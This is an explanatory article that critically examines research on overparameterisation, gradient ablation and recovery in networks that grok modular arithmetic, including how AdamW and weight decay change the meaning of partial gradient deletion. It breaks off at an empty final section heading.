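# Overparameterisation and recovery from ablation: do spare parameters give neural networks alternative routes?

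## What are overparameterisation, ablation and recovery?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the function gives good answers. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data or to represent its task, and the excess is its spare capacity. Researchers study what spare capacity is good for through ablation, which means removing or weakening part of the network, or part of the signal that trains it, to see what depends on that part. Sometimes performance survives the ablation or returns afterwards. Both outcomes are called recovery, and they can happen in quite different ways.

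In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (February 2026), Yongzhong Xu proposed that excess parameters give training several geometrically distinct ways to reach a solution that works on unseen examples, so that training can take another when one is blocked. With more tasks or fewer parameters, these alternatives would run out and training would become brittle. This proposal concerns networks that are still learning, and whether a trained network can lose parts without harm is a separate question.

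### Parameters, gradients and directions

Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network. To improve them, training needs a measure of error, the loss. When the task is to pick one answer from a list, the usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. The gradient then lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, again and again:

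w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the full list of parameters after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.001.

A network's parameters can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on single tasks. It has about 290,000 parameters, so its state at any moment is one point in a space of 290,000 dimensions. A direction in this space specifies how to change many weights at once in fixed proportions, such as raising one weight by three units for every unit taken off another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, stress that the parameters form a single vector with no obvious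 division into parts. The gradient is a vector in the same space, so an experimenter can split it into a component along some chosen directions and a component at right angles to them, delete part of one, and train the network with what remains.

Much work on the inside of networks deals with activation space rather than parameter space. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes as it processes an input; Xu's small transformer carries 128 of them at each input position from layer to layer. They differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed until the next training step. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading, transforming and writing it. Deleting a direction in activation space removes information from a network as it runs, whereas deleting a gradient direction in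 parameter space limits how the weights may change next, without removing anything the network already has.

### When does a network have parameters to spare?

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) gives the standard definition. Each training example sets an equation that the parameters must satisfy. The system is overparameterised if it has more parameters (m) than equations (n). Exact solutions then generally exist and form a continuous set, typically of dimension m − n, rather than isolated points. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) also arrives at m − n, where n is the number of data points.

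A toy example shows why this might matter for ablation. If two parameters, a and b, must satisfy a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, the only solution is a = 2, b = 1. If a is then held at zero, a crude ablation, no solution remains. We can restore a solution by dropping the second constraint, which allows b = 3, or by keeping both constraints and adding a third parameter, c. If the first constraint becomes a + b + c = 3, then b = −1, c = 4 is a solution.

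An experimenter can raise a network's spare capacity by adding parameters or removing tasks. Xu mainly varies the number of tasks, comparing a network that learns two kinds of arithmetic with an almost identical one that learns three. The three-task network has slightly more parameters, about 315,000 against 303,000, because each task needs its own output layer, but Xu still considers it to have less spare capacity.

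Counting equations is harder for real classifiers than for the toy case. As Liu and colleagues note, a task with n training examples and c possible answers yields n × c equations, since the network outputs a number for every answer. A network that learns addition modulo 97 from 4,704 examples faces 456,288 equations by this count, well above its 290,000 parameters, yet such networks classify every training example correctly. They can do this because a correct classification only requires the right answer to have the highest score, which is a much weaker requirement than an exact value for all 97 outputs. For these networks, "overparameterised" therefore has to mean, more loosely, having more parameters than the task needs. Xu infers this surplus from the number of tasks and does not measure the minimum directly.

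### Grokking and modular arithmetic

Xu's experiments use grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*. A network groks when it generalises to unseen examples long after it has memorised the training examples. The usual test task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Addition modulo 97 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The two numbers being added, x and y, each run from 0 to 96, so there are 9,409 pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random half of the pairs and holds out the other half.

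Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks in a Sudoku. A network can get the training half right by memorising its 4,704 answers, but it will then do no better than chance, about 1%, on the held-out half. A network that has learned the structure of addition can fill in the rest of the table.

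Grokking is odd because of the interval between fitting the training data and generalising to held-out data. In the best-known run from the 2022 paper, on division modulo 97, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Xu's single-task networks are much quicker, reaching 90% held-out accuracy on addition after about 2,900 steps. Xu counts a run as having grokked once held-out accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three checks in a row, but dates grokking to when accuracy first crosses 90%.

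A network's weights can keep changing after it gets every training example right, because a right answer given with 99.8% confidence still leaves a small gradient. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, traced the loss in their own run on addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100% around epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the training loss kept falling, from about 0.002 to about 0.0002, while held-out accuracy climbed.

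Generalisation can come so late in training that experimenters have to set a step budget, and they record a run as a failure if it has not generalised within that many steps. Some of these runs might have generalised with more training.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a step in the opposite direction. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give every parameter its own step size. It has become the default in many frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

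AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter, who introduced the method in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), separated this shrinking from the gradient step so that all weights decay at the same rate. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the factor applied to each weight at every step as one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. At Xu's usual learning rate of 0.001 and decay coefficient of 1.0, this factor is 0.999, so a weight that received no gradient would fall to about 37% of its value in a thousand steps. In an ablation experiment, the decay continues even in directions where the experimenter has removed the gradient.

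Weight decay has a large effect on grokking, though grokking does not require it. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes they tried. In Xu's two-task and three-task experiments, no network trained without it generalised within budgets of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. But the million-step division run had no weight decay, and neither did the runs of Tian and colleagues, although they used dropout, which randomly silences units during training.

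The choice of examples matters too, even when their number stays fixed. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues kept the network, the optimiser and the near-even split of 4,705 and 4,704 pairs, but always put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same half. Grokking disappeared in ten repetitions with different splits. Since a + b equals b + a, a random half of the table contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the sums, while a symmetric half contains only 50%. The number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to how tightly they constrain a network, and a failure to grok after an ablation means little without a run of the intact network on the same split.

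### Three kinds of recovery

Rerouting is recovery during training. The experimenter weakens or blocks some gradient directions, and the network learns the task anyway. In some of Xu's runs, for example, networks lost part of their gradient at every step and still learned to generalise on modular addition, but later. The delay alone does not prove that a network took a different path. If the experimenter removes 5% of a gradient component, the other 95% still points the same way, and the network may be following its old route more slowly.

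Compensation, which many papers call self-repair, happens in a trained network during a single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output, without any change to the weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer, a layer that moves information between words, with its output on unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer than it had in the intact model, which made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found that repair was imperfect in a smaller model.

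Relearning requires further training after the deletion. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. They then set the weights of half its neurons to zero, choosing the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining, it was back up to 0.915.

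The DistilBERT figures also show why evidence for one kind of recovery is not evidence for another. Right after the deletion, the surviving neurons compensated for almost nothing, yet relearning was fast. Retraining supplies labelled examples again, and a network can use them to build a replacement it did not have when the neurons were deleted. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, the later layer that compensated was already there. This does not show whether the model could have learned its facts without the ablated layer from the start, or how quickly it would relearn them after a deletion too large to offset. A network that learned despite a damaged gradient may also have no backup for anything it learned.

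### Redundancy of routes and redundancy of the solution

Xu proposes that excess parameters give training redundant routes, meaning many ways to arrive at a solution. The solution itself is redundant if the finished network can lose some of its parts without harm. A network can have redundant routes without a redundant solution, and Xu's own results suggest this combination. Xu took a finished two-task network and undid the smaller half of the changes that training had made to its weights. Accuracy fell to chance, even though these changes made up only 0.7% of the total change, measured by squared size. Scaling the whole change up or down by 5% had the same effect, although this tests how precisely the weights must be set more than whether any are superfluous. Xu describes such solutions as having "no redundancy".

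Other trained networks also have spare parts, including *Geneformer*, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that ablating related internal features together did less damage than the separate ablations would suggest. The damage was 0.74 times the expected amount for pairs and 0.59 times for triples, where 1.0 would mean no overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports something similar for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searching these models for the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the set of parts that produces it, finds structurally different circuits that do the same job. Both results come from models after training, and neither shows how many routes training could have taken to reach them. Relearning doesn't fit neatly under either spare parts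 in a trained network or alternative routes through training, because it starts from a damaged solution and still needs a route back.

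## How is part of the gradient removed during training?

In the single-task study, Xu trains each network twice. The baseline run is ordinary training, which Xu uses to find the few directions that account for most of the weights' movement. These directions form the execution subspace, which the paper calls the "execution manifold", and directions at right angles to it are transverse. In the ablated run, Xu removes part of the transverse gradient at every step and measures how much later the network generalises, if it does at all.

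### Finding the execution subspace

During the baseline run, Xu saves the attention weights every 100 steps. The network has two layers, each with four 128 × 128 attention matrices of 16,384 weights. A run on addition, which generalises after about 2,900 steps, produces roughly thirty snapshots of each matrix.

Xu subtracts the starting weights from each snapshot and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the resulting changes, one matrix at a time. PCA finds the direction along which the snapshots differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference, and so on. In the runs that grokked, the top direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance. Even a random walk tends to have a dominant direction, so Xu simulated random walks for comparison. The real figures were 5 to 20 standard deviations higher.

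Xu keeps the top two directions of each of the eight matrices, 16 in all, and pads each with zeros to make it a direction in the full space of about 290,000 parameters. QR decomposition then makes the directions perpendicular to each other and scales each to length one. The resulting directions are the columns of a matrix B.

B comes only from the eight attention matrices, which hold about 131,000 weights, or 45% of the total. The embeddings (which turn each input number into activations), the feed-forward layers and the output layer lie entirely outside the execution subspace, so all of their gradient counts as transverse. In the multi-task study, Xu saves every parameter, usually every 200 steps, and also runs PCA on the full list. Xu does this without centring the snapshots (subtracting their average), so the overall drift from start to finish remains as a direction of its own.

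### Splitting the gradient

The ablated run proceeds normally for 500 steps, by which time the network has memorised its training examples. From then on, Xu replaces the gradient g at every step with

g′ = g∥ + (1 − α) g⊥

Here g∥ = BBᵀg is the part of the gradient inside the execution subspace, and g⊥ = g − g∥ is the transverse part. The product Bᵀg is a list of 16 numbers, the gradient's components along the 16 directions. Multiplying by B turns them back into a vector with 290,000 entries. The deletion fraction α, called s in the single-task study, runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (no transverse gradient).

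Suppose a network has only two parameters, the execution subspace is the first axis, and the gradient is g = (3, 4). Then g∥ = (3, 0) and g⊥ = (0, 4), so at α = 0.5 the new gradient is (3, 2). Its length falls from 5 to 3.6, and its angle from the first axis falls from 53 to 34 degrees. At α = 1 the gradient becomes (3, 0), and the second parameter receives no training signal.

The split is far more uneven in the real network, where the execution subspace has only 16 of the 290,000 dimensions. A random vector would have less than 0.01% of its squared length in that subspace. The gradient probably has a larger share there, since the weights moved along it, but nearly all of the parameter space is transverse.

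The formula does not quite match the hypothesis Xu lists, that grokking requires motion along the execution manifold. The formula leaves g∥ at full strength at every value of α and shrinks only g⊥, so the experiment tests whether grokking requires motion transverse to the manifold. The paper's abstract also describes the result this way. Testing the hypothesis as worded would require shrinking g∥ instead, with the formula (1 − α) g∥ + g⊥.

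Weakening g∥ instead would also be a better test of rerouting. This would restrict the directions that the baseline run used most and leave the others unchanged, so a network that still generalised after losing all of g∥ could not simply have repeated the baseline run's main movement. Xu's formula weakens everything outside B by the same factor. Any alternative routes presumably run through transverse directions as well, so they lose the same share of their gradient as the transverse part of the original route.

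### Results on single tasks

Xu ran the experiment on the four operations that these networks learn to generalise (addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², all modulo 97), with three random seeds for each. Deletion fractions of 0.25 to 0.75 delayed grokking, and larger fractions delayed it more. At 0.75 the delay was 600–800 steps, which the paper reports as 20–25% of the baseline. At a fraction of 1, none of the 12 runs generalised.

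In the random-subspace control, Xu replaced the execution subspace with 16 random directions. At intermediate strengths this shifted grokking by fewer than 50 steps, but at α = 1 it also prevented grokking. Xu takes the difference between the two subspaces at intermediate strengths as evidence that grokking needs "specific learned directions", and the failure with both at α = 1 as evidence that any 16-dimensional subspace is too small to learn in.

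The control also rules out the simplest explanation of the delay, that the network had less transverse gradient to learn from. A random 16-dimensional subspace barely overlaps with the execution subspace, so at α = 0.75 the random version reduces nearly the whole gradient by three quarters, including nearly all of the transverse part that the original version reduces. It removes more gradient in total, yet has almost no effect. The important difference is that g∥, the execution part of the gradient, keeps its full strength in the original version but falls to about a quarter in the random one. So the delay seems to come from the execution part being too strong relative to the rest.

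The failures at α = 1 are less informative, because weight decay continues while the gradient is missing. With the execution subspace in B, the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layer receive no gradient from step 500 onwards. Decay alone would shrink these weights to less than 1% of their size after another 5,000 steps. A network in this condition would probably lose even what it had memorised, so its failure to generalise is weak evidence about whether the transverse directions contain something specifically required for grokking.

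### Brackets and commands

Xu also tried to make grokking happen sooner, by disturbing the weights in directions where the loss is strongly curved. The measure of curvature is the commutator defect. Starting from the same weights, one takes a gradient step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B, and compares the result with taking the two steps in the opposite order. If the gradients do not change over such short distances, both orders lead to the same weights. If they do change, the end points, θ(AB) and θ(BA), usually differ, and the defect is the distance between them divided by the lengths of the two steps:

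D = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖ηg(A)‖ × ‖ηg(B)‖)

In the runs that grokked, the defect began to climb 600–1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%. The vector between the two end points was almost entirely transverse to the execution subspace. Nearly any vector would be in a space this large, but the execution subspace held 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of this vector as a random subspace of the same size.

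To test whether the signal that comes before grokking is a cause or only a by-product, Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction every 50 steps, with pushes 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs in this experiment generalised at around step 3,200, no sooner than usual, and pushes in random directions made no difference either. The defect also rose to 30–50 times its early level in the operations that never grok, which is further evidence against it being a cause.

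Xu (2026) got a different answer on two other tasks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. In the Dyck task, a network with about 150,000 parameters reads a string of 24 brackets and must output how many brackets are still open at each position, after training on only 50 strings. In SCAN, a network with about 1.5 million parameters translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, after training on 2,048 examples. On both tasks, Xu trained a baseline, extracted its PCA directions and retrained from the same starting weights with one of four interventions.

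| Condition | Dyck: generalises after | SCAN: generalises after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 2,900 steps | about 9,500–17,500 steps |
| One large push along the commutator direction | about 1,500 steps | not within the budget |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | about 40% fewer steps | about 8,500 steps |
| Projection that removes transverse gradient | about 4,500 steps | about 28,500 steps |
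| Penalty on the transverse gradient | later than the baseline | not within the budget |

Suppressing the transverse gradient delayed or prevented grokking on both Dyck and SCAN, as it had on modular arithmetic. Amplifying the defect sped up grokking on Dyck, and mild amplification did so on SCAN, whereas the single-task study had found no effect. Xu suggests that modular arithmetic is the most rigid of the three tasks because its solution needs specific circuits that extra curvature cannot shortcut, while counting brackets is simpler and easier to reach.

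That may be so, but the interventions differed as well as the tasks. The arithmetic networks received a push every 50 steps, while the Dyck and SCAN networks received either a single push or repeated noise. The Dyck and SCAN experiments also had no random push to compare with the push along the commutator direction. Noise that was not aimed at the commutator produced most of the speed-up on Dyck, so any sufficiently large disturbance might have helped.

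The effects also look smaller next to the ordinary variation between runs. The Dyck baseline of 2,900 steps matches one of three seeds in the same paper's learning-rate sweep. The other two took 4,400 and 7,500 steps at the same learning rate with no intervention. A delay to 4,500 steps is well within that range, although both runs started from the same weights, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different seeds.

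The SCAN percentages are harder to reconstruct. Xu reports a 32% speed-up from noise and a 2.3-fold slowdown from projection, both relative to the fastest baseline seed. That seed took 9,500 steps, which would make the figures about 11% and threefold. The published figures fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. Ordinary SCAN runs in the sweep generalised after 6,500–7,200 steps at the same learning rate, sooner than the run with noise. The slowdown on SCAN is large enough to hold despite these discrepancies, but the speed-up may not be. The paper's comparison of the three tasks also lists a failed penalty run for modular arithmetic, which the single-task study does not describe.

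### Partial deletion under plain gradient descent

Whether "deletion" makes something unavailable to the network, as the word suggests, depends on α and the optimiser. This argument is based on the formula, not on a reported experimental result.

With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the ablated update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η M ∇L(w(t)), where M = BBᵀ + (1 − α)(I − BBᵀ)

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix like M is known as preconditioning. It changes how fast the weights move in different directions, but the loss itself stays the same. Here, movement along the execution subspace keeps its full learning rate, η, and movement in transverse directions has the lower rate (1 − α)η.

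When α is below 1, M never turns a non-zero gradient into zero. Training can therefore come to rest only at the loss's original stationary points, where the gradient is already zero, and a small enough step from any other point still lowers the loss. Removing 10% of the transverse gradient slows movement in every transverse direction by 10% but doesn't block it. Movement is blocked only when α = 1, and then in all but 16 directions.

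Slowing training along a direction can still affect the outcome. In an overparameterised network, solutions typically form a continuous set, and training stops at whichever one it reaches. Changing the relative speeds along different directions changes the path through parameter space, so an ablated network may reach a different solution even though every solution is still there. This would be rerouting in a weak sense, since the network would take a new path even though no direction was blocked.

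Weight decay complicates the picture, because AdamW applies it separately and projecting the gradient leaves it alone. For gradient descent with the same kind of decay and a decay coefficient λ, the update becomes

w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) w(t) − η M ∇L(w(t))

In transverse directions, the gradient step shrinks to 1 − α of its size, where α is the deletion fraction, while the decay stays the same. Decay therefore becomes stronger relative to the gradient by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is 1.11 at α = 0.1, 2 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.75.

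For example, suppose a single transverse weight w has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the decay coefficient is 1. In ordinary training, the gradient pulls w towards 1 and the decay pulls it towards 0, and the two balance at w = 0.5. The balance point moves to 0.33 at α = 0.5 and to 0.2 at α = 0.75, and at α = 1 the weight decays to zero. The stationary point of the loss is still at 1, but training settles further from it as α increases. If the decay had been part of the loss, as in older forms of regularisation, the projection would have weakened both pulls equally and the balance point would have stayed at 0.5 for any α below 1.

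The effect of relatively stronger decay on grokking is hard to predict. In Xu's two-task networks, raising the decay coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 brought grokking forward from about step 98,000 to about step 13,000, so the extra decay might partly make up for slower transverse movement. But too much decay would shrink the weights that the solution needs.

### Partial deletion under Adam

Xu uses AdamW, which responds differently. Leaving the decay aside, AdamW moves each parameter by

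−η m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are the running averages of the parameter's gradients and of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient halves, both m and √v halve, and as long as ε is negligible the step stays the same. The adjustment is fairly quick: at Xu's setting for the average of squares, the last hundred steps supply almost 90% of it.

Adam therefore largely cancels any rescaling that applies to the whole gradient, and most of what the deletion formula does is a rescaling of this kind. Taking out the common factor gives

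g∥ + (1 − α) g⊥ = (1 − α) × [ g∥/(1 − α) + g⊥ ]

After Adam cancels the factor in front, the transverse part returns to its original size and the execution part is larger than before. In the two-parameter example, (3, 2) is half of (6, 4), which is the original gradient with its first entry doubled. Deleting 10%, 50% or 75% thus resembles multiplying g∥ by 1.11, 2 or 4, respectively. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer have no execution part, so they should receive almost the same updates as in ordinary training. Weight decay would not become relatively stronger in transverse directions, because the gradient steps there keep their size.

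This would explain why Xu's random subspaces had so little effect. They contain almost none of the gradient, so the intervention shrinks nearly all of it by the same factor, and Adam cancels the change. Under plain gradient descent with α = 0.75, almost the whole network would have trained at a quarter of its learning rate. In Xu's experiments with different learning rates, the time to grok was roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so a quarter of the rate would delay grokking on addition from step 2,900 to around step 10,000. The observed shift was less than 50 steps. The comparison is imperfect, because lowering AdamW's learning rate also weakens its weight decay, but the gap is very large.

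Xu describes projecting the gradient, which implies that the projection comes before AdamW. The same observation fits this order. If the projection instead shrank AdamW's finished steps, nothing would cancel the shrinkage, and the random subspaces should have caused a clear delay.

On this reading, giving the execution directions four times their usual weight delays grokking by 20–25% in the single-task case. This is plausible, since the baseline run had already moved a long way in these directions while it was memorising. It is less clear how the 10% deletion, which would amplify these directions by a factor of only 1.11, could prevent grokking altogether in the two-task and three-task networks.

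The cancellation is only approximate because Adam scales each parameter separately. In the two-parameter example, Adam would undo the deletion completely, since the second parameter's own running average would restore its steps to full size. In a real network, the deletion has a lasting effect because each execution direction is spread over thousands of weights, so a single weight's gradient mixes execution and transverse parts. If the transverse part dominates, v shrinks with it and the amplification argument holds. If the execution part dominates, v hardly changes, and the deletion slows transverse movement much as it would under plain gradient descent. Both cases could occur in the same attention matrix.

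Because Adam scales each weight's gradient separately, its step can also leave the subspace that the gradient was projected onto. Suppose the gradient is projected onto the direction (1, 2) and equals (1, 2) at every step. Adam divides the entries by 1 and 2 respectively, so the weights move along (1, 1), and about a tenth of the step's squared length is perpendicular to (1, 2). For a direction with many entries that follow a bell curve, the perpendicular share is about 36%. Xu's optimiser was therefore probably not confined to 16 dimensions even at α = 1, although weights whose gradient was always zero would still have changed only through weight decay.

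Work on other problems faces the same difficulty. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that the leakage is at most proportional to how uneven Adam's scaling factors are, so there is none if all parameters share the same factor. *Subspace Networks* (2025), which aims to reduce communication when training across many machines, uses a single scaling factor for each row of a weight matrix so that the weights stay in their subspace. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), which tries to protect what a network has already learned, projects the final update instead of the gradient.

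Gradient clipping is another complication. Xu shortens any gradient longer than 1.0 to a length of 1.0. If clipping comes after the projection, the ablated gradients are already shorter and fewer of them reach the limit, which partly undoes the deletion on those steps. Adam cannot fully cancel this effect, because it varies from step to step. Clipping before the projection avoids the problem.

The constant ε matters once gradients become extremely small, which can happen after a network has fitted its training data. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a small network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁸. Late in training, ε was larger than √v for 87–100% of the parameters examined. The step was then close to m/ε multiplied by the learning rate, which is equivalent to gradient descent with momentum at a learning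 rate of 100,000. To check this, they continued training from step 20,000 with momentum-based gradient descent at that rate. The final effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses, was 103.8, compared with 104.8 under AdamW.

In this regime Adam no longer cancels a common rescaling, so deleting transverse gradient again slows transverse movement and makes weight decay relatively stronger in those directions. Deletion also brings the regime closer by shrinking √v while ε stays the same. However, Mehendale and Chopra observed this regime well after their network had grokked, using a squared-error loss and a hundredth of Xu's weight decay. Xu's stronger decay keeps pulling the weights away from a perfect fit, which probably keeps gradients larger. A run at α = 0.99 would help show whether ε is negligible. If it is, the embeddings and feed-forward layers should train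 almost normally even at that α; otherwise, they should nearly stop learning.

Other optimiser settings may also matter. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) reports faster grokking from an intervention with only three directions, but has so far shown this for only one combination of AdamW settings.

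## What happened when two-task and three-task networks lost part of the gradient?

In the multi-task study, Xu removed between 1% and 50% of the transverse gradient from networks that were learning two or three kinds of arithmetic at once. Small deletions delayed grokking, and deletions of 10–25% prevented it within the step budget, but at 50% the two-task network generalised again. Xu reports no such recovery in the three-task network and attributes the difference to spare capacity. That single run at 50% is the main experimental support for the idea that excess parameters give training alternative routes.

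### The two dose-responses

Both networks are two-layer transformers in which the tasks share everything except the output layer. The two-task network learns x + y and x × y modulo 97, and the three-task network also learns x² + y². The loss is the sum of the tasks' cross-entropies. Each entry in the table below comes from a single run with a weight decay of 1.0 and random seed 42. The two-task network had 50,000 steps to generalise and the three-task network had 60,000. The times are averages over the tasks, and a run fails if any task stays below 90% held-out accuracy.

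| Transverse gradient removed | Two tasks: steps to grok | Delay | Three tasks: steps to grok | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,050 | – | 22,400 | – |
| 1% | 18,100 | +29% | 28,400 | +27% |
| 2% | 21,050 | +50% | 36,200 | +62% |
| 3% | 23,400 | +67% | 32,500 | +45% |
| 5% | 36,900 | +163% | 32,000 | +43% |
| 7% | 42,500 | +203% | 50,100 | +124% |
| 10% | failed | – | failed | – |
| 15% | failed | – | failed | – |
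| 25% | failed | – | failed | – |
| 50% | 36,850 | +163% | no result reported | – |

The two-task network learned addition and multiplication within 300 steps of each other in every successful run. The three-task network always learned multiplication first, then x² + y², then addition.

Relative to its own baseline, the three-task network was delayed less than the two-task network at four of the five small deletions (up to 7%). At 5%, its delay was 43%, against 163% for the two-task network. These results do not support Xu's description of the three-task network as the more fragile of the two. In the three-task network at 7%, multiplication took 145% longer than at baseline and addition took 119% longer. Multiplication therefore slowed more in proportion, although Xu suggests that addition is more sensitive to deletion because the gap between the two tasks grew from 7,400 to 11,400 steps.

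In single-task networks, Xu had to remove 75% of the transverse gradient to delay grokking by 20–25%. Removing just 1% had a larger effect than that in the two-task network.

### Xu's explanation

Xu's explanation uses the concept of a center manifold, from dynamical systems theory. Around a point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves upwards in some directions, curves downwards in others, and is almost flat in the rest. A center manifold is a surface that runs through such a point along the flat directions, where movement is slow. Xu uses the term more loosely, for a narrow channel that leads from a memorising state to a solution that generalises.

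On this account, the two-task network has several such channels. Deleting up to 7% of the transverse gradient slows its progress along the main channel, and deleting 10–25% closes that channel without opening another. Deleting 50% disturbs training enough to push it into a second channel. The three-task network needs nearly all of its useful directions to represent three operations, so it has only one channel and cannot recover. Xu compares the threshold near 10% to percolation, as when water abruptly stops flowing through porous rock because the open pores no longer connect.

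It is hard to see how deleting more of the gradient would open a channel that deleting less does not. Under Adam, a partial deletion probably acts mostly as a stronger push along the execution subspace. Xu's account would then hold only if the weaker pushes, at 10–25% deletion, trapped the network and the stronger push, at 50%, freed it. This is possible because a hard push can move a network out of a region where a gentle one would leave it, but grokking times alone cannot confirm it.

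Xu also treats the shared threshold as a sign that it reflects the loss landscape in general. But both series of deletions jump from 7% to 10%, so the two thresholds could differ by up to three percentage points. A network with less spare capacity should presumably have failed at a smaller deletion.

Xu looks for the spare channels in the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss bends downwards along that direction, so the network can follow it out of the memorising state. (In dynamical systems theory, such directions belong to the unstable manifold, not the center manifold.) According to Xu, two-task networks still have spare directions of negative curvature after an ablation, while three-task networks need almost all of theirs.

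Xu computes only the most negative eigenvalue, which can't show how many ways out the networks had. At a weight decay of 1.0, it averaged −63 in the two-task networks and lay between −10 and −19 in the three-task ones. The two-task networks therefore had a steeper way out, which fits the account. But two-task networks trained without weight decay also reached about −50 and never generalised, and Xu concludes that negative curvature is not sufficient for grokking.

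### Directions needed to rebuild the solution

The other evidence for spare channels is a number Xu calls k*. Xu takes the total change in the weights over a finished, unablated run, keeps only the part that lies along the top k directions of that run's trajectory, and adds this part to the starting weights. The smallest k at which this partly rebuilt network exceeds 90% held-out accuracy on every task is k*.

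In the two-task network with seed 42 and a weight decay of 1.0, the top direction holds 95% of the trajectory's variance, but a network rebuilt from it alone gets only 3.5% of additions and 7.4% of multiplications right. Using six directions raises these to 81% and 94%, and using seven raises them to 96% and 98%, so k* is 7. The matching three-task network has a k* of 5. Averaged over three seeds at this weight decay, k* is 6.3 for two tasks and 4.3 for three.

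Xu infers that a third task confines the solution to fewer directions and leaves less slack. But in explaining the failed recovery, Xu writes that three-task networks need a larger minimum dimension, which contradicts both this inference and the measurements. Xu also states that two-task networks need more directions at all five weight decays, but at a weight decay of 0.3 the average is 5.7 directions for two tasks and 6.3 for three.

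A larger problem is that k* describes the path of one run. A two-task network with a k* of 7 may have taken a more winding path than a three-task network with a k* of 5 without having more routes available. Showing that a network has a second route would require two runs that reach good solutions along clearly different paths.

### Slow learning or a closed route?

The networks may have failed to grok at 10% deletion only because the runs ended too early. In the two-task network, raising the deletion from 5% to 7% added 5,600 steps, or 2,800 per percentage point. At that rate, the network would grok at around step 50,900 with 10% deleted, but its run ended at step 50,000. The three-task network's average delay grew by about 4,000 steps per point between 0% and 7%, which puts grokking at 10% near step 62,000, and its run ended at step 60,000. Addition, its slowest task, had already taken 56,000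 steps at 7%.

Xu could have run the ablated training for longer, since unablated runs with weak weight decay got up to 250,000 steps. Allowing as many steps at deletions of 10–25% would show whether the routes had closed or training had slowed down.

The budget does not explain the run at 50%, though. The same extrapolation predicts that the network would generalise after step 160,000, but it did so before step 37,000. If the other entries are right, the two-task network learned faster with half of its transverse gradient missing than with a tenth.

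There is no corresponding run for the three-task network. Xu writes that three-task networks do not recover at any deletion of 10% or more, but their results stop at 25%. Neither network recovered at any fraction of 10% or more that was tested on both, so the claimed difference between them depends on a run that was done only on the two-task network.

Even a failure at 50% would be hard to interpret, because Xu stopped the three-task run at 60,000 steps. If the three-task network recovered as well as the two-task one, taking 2.62 times as long as at baseline, addition would reach 90% at about step 67,000 and the run would count as a failure. The two-task network had 3.6 times its baseline time to finish, while the three-task network had only 2.7 times.

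### Two results for the same deletion

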